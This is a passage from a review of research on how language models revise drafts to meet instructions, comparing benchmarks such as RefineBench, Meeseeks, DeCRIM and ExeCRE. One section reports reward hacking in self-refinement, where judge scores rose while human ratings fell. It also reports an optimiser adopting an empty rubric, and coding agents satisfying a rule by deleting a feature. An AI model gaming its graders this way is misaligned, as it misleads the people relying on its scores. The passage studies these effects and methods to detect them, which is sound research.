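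Later experiments meet different parts of the standard. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* states its requirements in the opening prompt, uses programs to report every remaining violation, and gives different revisers the same drafts so that a good first draft isn't mistaken for good revising. Its main results have no resampling control. Verma and *Falsification, Not Exposure* include both that control and generic feedback, but they test small models on short programs. None of these experiments applies all five comparisons to ordinary instructions with several requirements.

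### When one judge both advises and grades

Using the same judge to write the feedback and grade the revision hides the judge's mistakes. Suppose it wrongly reports that the shop's email doesn't apologise. The reviser adds a second apology, the judge accepts it, and the experiment records a successful correction. If the judge fails to notice that the email doesn't offer a repair, neither the feedback nor the final score will reveal the omission. Meeseeks uses its evaluator's verdicts for both feedback and grading, although the risk is smaller because the evaluator is rarely wrong.

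Revision can also make the judge less reliable. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 college application essays over five rounds. One copy of the model acted as the judge, commenting on the essay and scoring it from 1 to 10, and another revised it. Three human annotators also scored each version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence of edits.

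With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving by both measures. This divergence is *reward hacking*, in which a score rises without the quality it is supposed to measure. It happened without any training, because the author model adapted to the comments in its prompt.

Poor judging alone doesn't explain the gap between GPT-3.5's scores and the human ones. When Pan and colleagues gave another copy of the model each essay without the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human scores. The gap appeared when the author and judge were both given the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when they shared three rounds instead of one. When they were given different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but less, and the human ratings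 of its essays rose in the later rounds. Both models are old and the sample was small, so the size of the effect is mostly of historical interest.

Faulty grading can still make a bad revision look like an improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was close to the typical reference score. The system then adopted the empty rubric as an improvement. This is a field report about prompts rather than a controlled study of revised texts, but a revision loop can exploit faulty grading in the same way.

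Recent work on training offers a way to detect the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each response with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family, then tracks the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger one rejects. If the training judge were just consistently generous, all its scores would be inflated by about the same amount, which wouldn't explain why they rise while the stronger judge's fall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the second grading with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and takes their unanimous verdict. Researchers could apply either method to revisions by grading each round with both the judge that wrote the feedback and an outside one, then checking whether the gap widens.

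The outside grader should read each draft in a fresh context that doesn't reveal which round or condition the draft came from. The grader should preferably be a different model from the writer.

Programs should check every requirement they can, and Wahi recommends that a failed programmatic check always override a model's approval. But a reviser can pass these checks in unwanted ways too. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), some coding agents complied with a rule about how to organise a program by deleting a feature instead of moving it. A reviser could likewise get the shop's email under 100 words by dropping any mention of the faulty screen, since none of the six requirements covers it.

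A few extra questions that the reviser never sees can catch such losses and show whether the reviser is fitting its text to the feedback. When Erata and colleagues reused the same questions for every round of feedback, scores on those questions averaged 3.7 points higher than on the hidden ones, compared with 0.1 when they drew new questions each time. Reuse still produced the best descriptions as measured by the hidden questions, at 90.8% against 88.5%, so the improvement was real but smaller than the scores on the reused questions suggested.

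People can then check a random sample of the verdicts. The sample should include requirements that the grader marked as still met, since a sample of repairs alone would miss new violations. If reviewers reject 10 of 100 randomly chosen repairs, the true share of false repairs is probably between 5% and 18%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a badly inflated fix rate but too wide to confirm a two-point advantage for one style of feedback.

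## Results with feedback from outside the model

Telling a model which requirements its draft violates nearly always raises its score. The published gains range from a few percentage points to almost 85. The largest gains come from a test in which the models learned of many requirements only from the feedback.

### RefineBench with and without feedback

That test, *RefineBench*, dates from November 2025 and has 1,000 problems with an average of 9.9 checklist items each. Nearly half the problems are in mathematics and statistics. The others come from nine other fields and include law questions from the California Bar Exam and essay questions from South Korean universities. Some institutions supplied grading checklists, but for most problems GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a checklist from the question and a reference answer, and the researchers edited it. Experts with doctorates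 reviewed a sample of 854 items and judged 96.1% appropriate.

A model answers the question and then has four chances to revise, for five turns in total. After each turn, GPT-4.1 marks every item yes or no, and the answer passes only if it meets them all. In *unguided* revision, the prompt instructs the model to keep improving its answer, or to stop if it finds nothing left to refine. In *guided* revision, the prompt lists the items that the last answer failed and rewords each question as advice, so "Does the response accurately…?" becomes "The response should accurately…".

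The table shows the share of answers that passed for eight of the 34 models.

| Model | First answer | Turn 5, unguided | Turn 2, guided | Turn 5, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 98.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | 18.7% | 74.8% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
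| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 6.9% | 44.9% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1% | 5.8% | 45.0% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 15.9% | 30.1% |

Over four revisions, every model gained at least 22 points with feedback, while none gained or lost more than 2.6 without it. All 34 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably start from better first answers.

The abstract overstates the results when it describes proprietary and large open models as reaching "near-perfect levels" with feedback. Only 11 of the 34 models finished above 90%, and Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models in the test, finished at 64.9%.

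GPT-5's first answers were the second best, but it finished behind several much weaker models. The 21% of its final answers that failed met only about 10% of their checklist items on average, compared with 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed answers. Such low scores look more like the result of empty or cut-off text than of poor revision. The experiment capped output at 10,000 tokens, and GPT-5's reasoning may have used them up.

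Even guided revision broke things. Between the second and third turns, the share of Llama 3.1 405B's answers that passed rose from 45.0% to 54.9%, but the share of items they met fell from 82.8% to 78.3%. That round of revision therefore broke more items than it repaired, although the prompt listed every failure that GPT-4.1 had found. (For a few other models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, the paper gives two different item-level rates for the same first answers. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are consistent.)

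Unguided revision could do much more damage than the pass rates show. DeepSeek-R1 passed 8.5% of problems on its second turn and 8.6% on its third, but the share of items it met fell from 44.3% to 33.7% in the same revision. By the paper's count of changed verdicts, R1 repaired about 14% of the violated items and broke about 43% of the ones it had met. It also used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens when revising than on its first answer.

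Law was a partial exception to the flat results without feedback, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 5.0. A model may notice an issue it left out when it rereads a legal essay, but it seldom finds the missing idea by rereading a failed proof.

### How much the feedback gave away

The opening prompt didn't include the checklist, so a model revising without feedback had to guess the grading criteria. Guided revision told the model what some of the criteria were and which of those it had failed. Either piece of information could have produced the gap between 98.4% and 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.1, so the gap doesn't establish that the model can fix almost anything once someone points out the fault.

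In a further condition that separates the two, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist at each revision but didn't tell them which items they had failed.

| Model | Information at each revision | First answer | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | whole checklist, no verdicts | 4.7% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 48.2% |
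| Llama 3.1 70B | failed items | 4.7% | 43.2% | 59.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.1% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | whole checklist, no verdicts | 29.5% | 70.7% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | failed items | 29.5% | 76.4% | 87.9% | 94.7% |

After one revision, Llama did slightly better with the checklist than with a list of its failures, and Gemini did almost as well with the checklist as with the list. By the fifth turn, the checklist alone had produced about two-thirds of the gain Llama made with the list of failures, and 71% of Gemini's. So most of the improvement came from being given the criteria.

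With only the checklist, both models made nearly all their progress in the first revision, while with lists of failed items their scores kept rising until the end. Part of this difference may come from the prompts. The checklist prompt let a model stop when it thought it had finished, even if it was wrong, whereas the guided prompt, which listed the failed items, required another revision.

*RefineBench* offers a different interpretation, that models can refine their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. In the unguided condition, this is true only in the sense that the models struggled to guess what was on a checklist they had not seen. Putting the checklist in the opening prompt would settle the matter, but no condition did this. When Huang and colleagues put the equivalent requirements in the opening prompt for the word-list task in *Self-Refine*, the first drafts improved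 so much that revision made them worse.

The condition with half the feedback has the same weakness. For a problem with ten checklist items, the feedback could cover only five, and the model had to work out the other five. Models handled the items covered by the feedback well but still struggled with the rest. If nobody could have inferred the remaining criteria from the question, this is weak evidence about whether a model can find violations of requirements it has read.

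The ten example problems in the appendix show how much a checklist item could reveal. In one biology problem, the model is given eight kinds of mimicry, camouflage and warning signal, each with two species and a trait, and has to identify the three entries that are entirely correct. One checklist item, which tests whether the response lists only the correct entries, includes the answer, "(i.e., 1, 4, and 8)". A model that failed this item would find the answer in its feedback and only have to copy it.

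Other items reveal the hard part of a problem but not the final answer. In a probability question, a marble jumps at random between numbered bins until it lands on a portal or a torch. The key insight is that its chance of escape is the same from every bin on one side of the pair, and a checklist item states that this chance is linear or constant away from the portal and the torch. A bar exam question asks what remedies a buyer has when the seller of a lakeside plot backs out. The question names no remedies, but its 15-item checklist includes restraining orders, correction of the contract, forced completion of the sale and a lower price if the seller cuts down the oak trees. One item also states that the seller's main defence is unlikely to succeed.

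This was partly because the models that wrote the checklists were instructed to make each item very specific, for instance by checking whether a response reached a certain intermediate conclusion from the reference answer. Specific items are easier to grade, but they also reveal more of the answer when used as feedback.

A chess question is at the other extreme. The model is given the moves of a game and has to name who played White. The checklist item is whether the response correctly identifies the player, which is no more helpful as feedback than "try again". The ten examples show that feedback in this experiment could range from a bare rejection to the solution, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they can't show how often an item gave away an answer.

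GPT-4.1 wrote the feedback and graded the responses using the same checklist. Its grading prompt contained the question, the response and the checklist, but no reference answer. To grade the chess response, it would have had to recognise the game from its moves and know that Magnus Carlsen played White, so it might have accepted the wrong name. In a check based on 100 problems, GPT-4.1 agreed with experts 90% of the time. If 3% of the checklist items it accepted were actually violated, and these errors were independent, about a quarter of the answers that passed a ten-item checklist would contain a violation (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26).

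The gains are still useful evidence about cases where a person reads a draft and then explains what else they wanted. That person is also disclosing new requirements, and the results suggest that strong models can incorporate several of them at once. But the 98.4% figure doesn't estimate how well a model corrects violations of an instruction it has already read.

### When the instruction states every requirement

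Meeseeks, the April 2025 benchmark from Wang and colleagues, comes closer to that situation. Its prompts state the requirements from the start, such as 32 informal comments and 40 formal ones, each seven words long.

The best model, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, increased its share of fully satisfied tasks from 58.3% to 78.1% over three turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had the largest gain, from 35.9% to 66.1%, and GPT-4o-mini had the smallest, from 26.5% to 39.5%. According to the paper, most models improved by "over 50 percentage point", but the largest gain in its results is 30.2 points. The claim is true only as a relative increase, since seven of the 11 models raised their success rate by more than half of its starting value.

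Several models appear in both benchmarks, so their results can be compared after the same number of revisions. The RefineBench figures are for guided revision.

| Model | RefineBench, turn 1 | RefineBench, turn 3 | Meeseeks, turn 1 | Meeseeks, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (medium) | 19.5% | 92.2% | 57.8% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 77.7% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5% | 76.3% | 27.8% | 42.8% |
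| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 55.7% | 31.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8% | 54.5% | 26.5% | 39.5% |

All five models started lower on RefineBench than on Meeseeks but finished higher. Many first answers on RefineBench probably failed because the model hadn't seen the criteria, and feedback fixed that at once. On Meeseeks, the models already knew the criteria, so whatever caused the first failure was often still there when they tried again. If RefineBench problems were simply harder, its scores should have stayed lower after revision too.

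The two tests aren't directly comparable, because they ask for different things. RefineBench items usually call for a missing point or a step in an argument, which a model can often add without changing the rest. Many Meeseeks requirements are about exact quantities. By the third turn, models met between 93% and 97% of requirements about a text's theme but only 49% to 81% of those about word counts. They met 44% to 67% of mixed-language requirements, such as using equal amounts of Chinese and English. As in COLLIE, giving a model an exact count doesn't enable it to control length.

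Wang and colleagues found that feedback narrowed the gap between reasoning models and other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking led the version without it by 12.3 points on the first turn and by 3.6 on the third. The version without thinking also recovered a larger share of the tasks it had failed at first, a net 47% compared with 42% for the thinking version, so its greater room for improvement doesn't fully explain the narrowing. The proposed explanation is that feedback replaces some of the checking that a reasoning model would do itself. That is plausible, though the tasks that a reasoning model fails may also be harder to correct.

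Extra attempts could explain the Meeseeks gains, but disclosure can't. The earlier calculation for GPT-4o showed that three tries without feedback might have produced a similar result.

### Repairing code

Programmers also give models lists of conditions, such as which library to use, how to name variables and how fast the program must run. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) introduced MultiCodeIF, which has 2,021 tasks of this kind in 14 programming languages. The researchers gave two models up to four rounds to repair each failed program. The repair prompt contained the old code, the original task and the violated requirement.

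| Rounds of repair | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| 4 | 83.4% | 78.6% |

These figures, from July 2025, probably show steady progress on tasks with a single requirement rather than on complex instructions. The starting scores of 63.0% and 62.1% are identical to the two models' averages on the benchmark's 1,526 single-requirement tasks. On tasks with four requirements about data structures, the same models satisfied every requirement only 20.6% and 18.8% of the time.

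When a task has only one requirement, a draft can't partially satisfy it in the sense used here, and naming the violated requirement adds nothing to saying that the program failed. The feedback was therefore close to a bare rejection. Claude still fixed roughly a fifth to a quarter of its remaining failures in each of the first three rounds, but only 6% in the fourth. Retrying alone could account for much of this, because the experiment didn't include a comparison with fresh attempts.

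Feedback from running a program contains more information. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 up to ten attempts at programming problems, including 32 that the models had often failed. The model received the error message after a crash, and the test case, the expected output and its own output after a wrong result. The two reasoning models improved consistently and by much more than the other two, and all four fixed crashes and syntax errors more easily than faulty logic.

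This seems to contradict the narrowing gap in Meeseeks, but a Meeseeks report identifies the violated requirement. When the feedback is a failed test case, the model has to work out the cause itself, which should favour a reasoning model.

When a program ran too slowly, the feedback was "Optimize the time complexity of your algorithm." Zhang and Kothari also added that sentence to the opening prompt on 200 problems where efficiency mattered. All four models then wrote substantially fewer failing Java programs before receiving any feedback. If a loop gave this advice only after a program timed out, its measured gains would include repairs that the same sentence in the opening prompt could have made unnecessary.

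### Coding agents with dozens of rules

A coding agent has to follow instructions from several places at once, including the user's request, the system prompt and rule files stored with the project. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 217 tasks, which have an average of 32.7 checks each. In tests from January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of eight models, passed 85.6% of the checks but passed every check on only 28.1% of tasks.

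For four models, the researchers collected tasks on which the agent had passed some checks and failed others. They turned the failed checks into explicit constraints, added them to the user's request and measured performance again.

| Model | All checks passed, before | All checks passed, after | Gain in points | Individual checks passed, before | Individual checks passed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
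| ChatGLM-4.6 | 21.4% | 38.2% | 16.79 | 87.1% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.5% | 35.3% | 11.76 | 85.4% | 87.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 34.1% | 44.2% | 10.08 | 85.9% | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.4% | 45.6% | 7.20 | 89.0% | 90.6% |

The gains in full success look fairly large, but the changes in individual checks are small. If these tasks had the average number of checks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 3.6 per task before the feedback and 3.1 after it, even though the new request listed the failed checks. Either the agent ignored much of the feedback or it broke other rules while following it. The paper gives only net figures, so we can't tell which happened. Full success could still rise noticeably because some tasks had been only one or two checks short.

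The experiment has no resampling control, so it can't establish Ding and colleagues' conclusion that outside feedback is effective for every model. The starting scores are also puzzling, because a sample of partial failures should have a full success rate of zero. The rates instead range from 21% to 38%, higher than the same models scored on the whole benchmark, and the paper doesn't explain why.

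The smallest gain, Claude Opus 4.5's, may be due to chance. Its percentages fit a rise from 48 to 57 successes in 125 tasks, and two runs of the same agent could easily differ by that much. Ding and colleagues instead suggest that its remaining failures came from deep logical flaws, which feedback about instructions wouldn't fix. ChatGLM-4.6's figures fit a rise from 28 to 50 successes in 131 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

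The checks covered instructions that the agent had already received, so the feedback revealed no hidden criteria of the kind found in RefineBench. It did move rules to a more prominent place, the user's request. In a separate set of 32 tasks with deliberately conflicting instructions, all eight models followed the user's request over the project's documentation at least two-thirds of the time, and one did so in 95.7% of cases. An agent that overlooked a rule in a project file may therefore be more likely to follow it once it appears in the request. Repeating the most important rules in the initial request might produce some of the same gain.

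### What real users do

*RefineBench* analyzes 159,134 queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and reports that about 10% were requests for some kind of refinement. The figure is approximate because a small Llama model classified the queries.

In a much larger study from August 2026, Yijia Shao and four colleagues at Stanford analysed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's usage data. Illingworth (2026) summarises the results in *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That*. Something went wrong in 49.7% of the conversations. The model contributed to the problem in 38.6% and the user in 19.4%, mostly by saying too little. Users tried to fix the problem 78.7% of the time.

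Challenging the model's reasoning was productive in 81.5% of cases, asking for something simpler in 80.3%, and correcting a specific factual error in 76.8%. Illingworth ranks rephrasing the same request last because it failed 19.8% of the time, and advises people to explain what is wrong instead of rewriting their prompts.

These numbers don't support the advice, though it may still be sound. If every attempt was either productive or a failure, rephrasing worked 80.2% of the time, which is better than correcting a specific error. The ranking makes sense only if the study also had an intermediate category. Even then, it would be comparing different situations, because people choose how to respond based on what went wrong. A user who can name a factual error may be dealing with a harder problem than one who only wants a simpler explanation. The categories also don't show whether a revision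 met more of the user's requirements.

The finding about users who don't say enough is more useful here. When someone adds a missing requirement after seeing the draft, the next answer improves because the instruction is more complete. Because its checklist is hidden, RefineBench resembles many ordinary conversations more closely than Meeseeks does. Its results are relevant to how well a model responds to late information, but they overstate how well it corrects itself.

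Real feedback is probably much less detailed than the reports in these benchmarks. Illingworth examined moments when something had gone wrong in 366 sessions of personal use over three weeks. In 71.8% of them, the user only said that the output was wrong and left the model to work out the fix. Another 22.9% were rephrasings, and only 3.8% named a specific error. This is one person's record and may not be typical. The larger Stanford study found a related problem. Users reworked and criticised the output more as the stakes rose, but in the highest-stakes category they did so less and concentrated on understanding what the model had written.

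## Results when the model must find its own violations

When a user says only that a draft is wrong, the model must find the fault itself. RefineBench's unguided runs tested this ability poorly because the models were not shown the checklist they were violating. A fairer test puts every requirement in the instruction and then has the model check its own draft.

### DeCRIM and the weakest link

Ferraz and colleagues ran such a test in 2024 with Mistral 7B, a small open model that is now mostly of historical interest. Their method, DeCRIM, has four steps:

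1. **Draft.** Mistral answers the instruction, which ends with a reminder to follow every constraint.
2. **Decompose.** A model lists the requirements in the instruction.
3. **Critique.** A critic judges each requirement separately and names the violated ones. If it finds none, the draft is final.
4. **Refine.** Mistral rewrites the draft after reading the instruction, the draft and the criticism.

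The last two steps alternate for up to ten rounds. Mistral always rewrote the draft, but the researchers varied what produced the checklist and what judged the draft. The table shows full satisfaction rates on IFEval and on RealInstruct, their set of 302 real requests.

| Checklist | Critic | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none (first draft only) | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Mistral's own | Mistral | 75.2% | 60.1% |
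| Mistral's own | Mistral, trained to judge | 80.5% | 60.8% |
| Correct | Mistral | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Correct | Mistral, trained to judge | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| Correct | GPT-4 | – | 68.2% |
| Correct | the strongest available | 93.7% | 80.4% |

The paper reports relative gains of 4.8% on RealInstruct and 1.2% on IFEval "even with weak feedback and no external data". Those gains came from using a critic that had learned to judge by training on GPT-4 Turbo's written reasoning. Without that training, Mistral lost 1.6 points on RealInstruct and gained nothing on IFEval. All of these figures are generous, since each comes from the best round of its run.

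When Mistral revised its RealInstruct responses unaided, the share of individual requirements met rose from 88.6% to 88.9%, but the share of responses meeting every requirement fell. Some revisions must have fixed violations in drafts that still had others, while some introduced violations into drafts that had met every requirement.

Supplying a correct checklist added 1.9 to 4.1 points, depending on the critic and the test. Replacing the trained critic with the strongest one then added 11.3 points on RealInstruct and 15.5 on IFEval. Finding the violations was therefore the main bottleneck for Mistral. Relative gains were 7.3% on RealInstruct and 8.0% on IFEval with the correct checklist, and rose to 22.0% and 33.8% with the strongest critic.

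On IFEval, the strongest critic was the benchmark's own code checker, but 19.6% of instructions still had a violation after Mistral's revisions. Mistral repaired only about half of the drafts that failed at first, so its ability to rewrite also limited the results. The RealInstruct figure is harder to trust because GPT-4 Turbo both criticised the drafts and graded them.

Ferraz and colleagues also had Prometheus-2, an open judge model, compare the overall quality of each revised response with its first draft. When the revisions were based on Mistral's own checklist and the trained critic, Prometheus-2 preferred the revision in 37.1% of RealInstruct cases and the draft in 22.0%. On IFEval, it preferred the revision in 17.1% of cases and the draft in 29.5%. Ferraz and colleagues attribute this reversal to IFEval's harder requirements, some of which they consider unachievable.

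### Letting tools do the judging

*Divide-Verify-Refine* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses tools instead of the model to check responses. Three small models correctly judged whether a response met a given requirement only 53% to 57% of the time, close to guessing. When the same models selected a tool to do the check, they chose the right one at least 93% of the time.

In Divide-Verify-Refine, the model splits the instruction into requirements and matches each one to one of 21 tools, filling in details such as "exactly 4 bullet points". Most of the tools are short Python programs. Each tool returns either "true" or a sentence that gives the measured value and the change needed, for example that the text has two bullet points and needs two more. The model then repairs one violation at a time. The system saves each repair that passes its check, and the model's prompt includes up to eight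 saved repairs of the same kind of requirement.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 6,000 synthetic instructions with one to six requirements. These are the full satisfaction rates for instructions with six:

| Method | What guides the next attempt | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | – | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Reflexion | the model's own criticism | 25.7% | 5.8% |
| Rejection sampling | nothing; tools select among fresh drafts | 36.3% | 6.8% |
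| ReAct | whether the draft passed | 37.2% | 10.7% |
| CRITIC | which requirements failed | 43.2% | 18.1% |
| Divide-Verify-Refine | the failure, the change needed and earlier repairs | 49.6% | 23.4% |

The models' own criticism helped them almost not at all. Rejection sampling, which drew five fresh drafts, controls for the effect of resampling, and for Llama it accounts for 11.0 of the 24.3 points that Divide-Verify-Refine gained. The remaining 13.3 points are good evidence that the feedback itself helped, though Divide-Verify-Refine repairs violations one by one and may have used more model calls than rejection sampling.

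Mistral's result with rejection sampling is oddly low. If all the instructions were equally hard, five independent drafts would raise a 6.3% success rate to about 28% (1 − 0.937⁵). The measured 6.8% means either that Mistral failed nearly the same instructions every time or that something was wrong with the selection. The evidence that feedback helps more than retrying is therefore weaker for Mistral than for Llama.

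Mistral made the largest improvement for any type of requirement, avoiding commas 24% of the time in first drafts and 73% after revision with a tool that reported where each comma was. Llama's success with length requirements rose from 69% to 84%. Starting with a large library of earlier repairs made little difference, since Llama reached 49.2% when the library started empty.

The model can also miss a violation by choosing the wrong tools. Llama 3.1 8B selected exactly the right set for only 62% of instructions and left out about one in eight of the tools it needed. If it leaves out the word counter, the loop can stop while the text is still too long. The method also needs a suitable tool for every requirement. GPT-4o wrote 21 checking programs, of which 20 worked properly, but such programs can't check whether the shop's email apologises.

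### Checklists and separate judgments

For requirements like the apology, the model can at least use a checklist to structure its own judgment. In Self-TICK, the revision method that Cook and colleagues built on TICK, the model checks its draft against a checklist it generated, then revises using the items it judges unmet.

Wan and colleagues tried one round of Self-TICK on the five reasoning tasks where they had tested Self-Refine, and it did even worse. Mean accuracy fell from 34% to 32% for GPT-4o, from 73% to 49% for o3-mini and from 69% to 45% for DeepSeek-R1. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because o3-mini's fall from 86.7% to zero on Game of 24 looks more like a change in answer format than a loss of arithmetic ability. Without that task, o3-mini's mean still falls from 69.5% to 61.0% and R1's from 64.5% to 52.5%. On 30 competition mathematics problems from 2024, R1 changed six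 correct answers to incorrect ones and corrected none of its mistakes.

Checklists are poorly suited to these tasks, because answering an item such as "Is the final answer correct?" requires the model to solve the problem again. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Self-TICK performs on ordinary instructions.

Wan and colleagues got better results from their own method, which doesn't ask for criticism. The model first restates the problem as a template containing its variables, restrictions and expected answer format, and then uses the template to write a new solution. GPT-4o rose from 34% to 51%, o3-mini from 73% to 78% and R1 from 69% to 72%. The template resembles a checklist that the model uses for writing instead of judging. The result is also similar to that of the word-list experiment, in which a clearer opening prompt helped more than a round of criticism, though here the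 model supplied the clarification itself.

Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, keeps self-criticism but splits it into smaller tasks for Llama 3.3 70B. A stronger model first extracts the task and the requirements. Llama then checks its response for structural faults, such as pointless repetition, and regenerates it if it finds any. Next, Llama scores the response on each requirement separately, using a prompt written for that type of requirement. For length requirements, a program counts the characters, so Llama only has to decide whether the count is in range. Finally, Llama edits only the faulty passages, because Park found that full rewrites often dropped correct material.

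GPT-4o-mini preferred the revised response to the first draft in 65.8% of comparisons that considered both quality and adherence to the instruction. But Park compared only revisions that Llama itself scored higher than the first draft, which was the case for 11,686 of 30,000 responses (39%). The preference rate therefore doesn't show what happens when a model revises everything it writes.

The same selection affects Park's finding that improvement levels off after about three loops. That curve tracks overall quality as judged by GPT-4o-mini, so requirement satisfaction might level off earlier or later.

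Replacing the separate judgments with one prompt that covered every requirement hurt results more than any other change Park tried. The preference rate fell to 48.1%, and the system could extract a usable score from only 52.7% of evaluations, down from 97.3%. Much of the benefit of separate judgments may therefore come from getting Llama to produce output that the software can read, rather than from more accurate judging.

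### Repairs from a generated diagnosis

In a recent experiment, a small model could rarely use the diagnosis it was given. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *NLPG*, mainly study how an AI agent can store lessons from past failures, but they also tested whether such lessons help repair the responses that prompted them. Qwen3-8B answered 150 IFBench instructions, and the benchmark's official programs failed 98 of the responses. The system produced a usable diagnosis for 91 of these. Qwen then revised each response once, and the official programs graded the revisions.

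The diagnoses came from a pipeline with a critic model, which the paper doesn't name, rather than from Qwen alone. The critic received failure signals derived from the official checker, so the hardest part of finding the violation was already done. Even so, only 77.6% of the diagnoses that Liu and colleagues audited pointed to a requirement that had really failed.

| Responses | Number | Changed by revision |
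|---|---|---|
| Failed at first | 91 | 8 repaired |
| Passed at first | 52 | 1 broken |

The repair rate was 8.8%. Also naming the officially failed requirements in the prompt didn't help; Qwen then repaired seven. No response that had failed a requirement about repetition, sentences or particular words passed after revision.

Liu and colleagues counted 97 violations in the 91 responses, so at most six responses had more than one. This complicates their conclusion that Qwen's main difficulty was meeting several requirements at once. Qwen may have struggled to fix a single violation without breaking other requirements, or it may have been unable to meet the requirement at all, as small models often are with exact counts.

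Only one response broke, which looks reassuring but provides little evidence about false alarms. For responses that had passed, Qwen was only instructed to preserve what was already satisfied and was never told that anything was wrong.

### When the draft was already right

In DeCRIM, 76.8% of Mistral's first drafts on RealInstruct met every requirement. To improve on that, Mistral had to fix failing drafts at more than 3.3 times the rate at which it spoiled passing ones, according to the earlier break-even formula. Ferraz and colleagues partly blame needless revision of good drafts for their flat results.

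In programming, for example, a model can write tests for its own program and get the tests wrong. A correct program then appears to fail, and the model changes code that was already right. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to screen out such tests. Its system has the model write ten simple, slow programs for the same problem and runs them on about 300 random inputs. It estimates how reliable each program is from how their outputs agree, and uses the best one to produce the expected outputs for the tests. If none seems reliable enough, the system uses the public tests that come with the problem.

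With GPT-5.2 on 182 competition problems, this cut the average number of cases where correct code received misleading feedback from 113.2, under a representative earlier method, to 14.0. GPT-5.2's first programs were correct on about 114 of the problems. If each case is a different program, the earlier method criticised almost every correct one. The share would be lower if some programs were counted more than once, which is possible because the loops ran for up to 20 rounds.

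The final success rates show how much the source of the criticism matters. ConTested has the model improve its program and tests together. The method normally includes help from people or a stronger model, but here each model worked alone. TextGrad uses a language model's criticism instead of generated tests.

| Model | Single program | ConTested | TextGrad | ExeCRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 55.6% | 69.9% | 72.8% |
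| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.5% | 43.6% | 52.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.4% | 16.2% | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 7.7% | 19.4% | 21.0% |

With ConTested, all four models did worse than they had with a single attempt, and Llama lost more than half of its successes. ExeCRE's lead over TextGrad is only one to three points, much smaller than one might expect from the drop in misleading feedback. Many false alarms apparently don't break the final program, because the model either leaves it unchanged or writes a new version that also works.

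A checklist judge could do the same by checking each requirement several times and leaving out any violation on which its verdicts disagree. The reviser would then be told about fewer false faults, but would also miss some real ones.

CorrectBench, a comparison of 11 correction methods in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), measures how often models fix wrong answers and how often they spoil right ones. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given separate sets of wrong and right answers to correct using chain-of-verification, a method in which the model writes questions to check an answer and then revises it. Claude fixed 40.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. But applying each test's two rates to Claude's own first-answer accuracy gives almost no gain on two of the three tests (last column below).

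| Test | First answers right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Implied change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 points |
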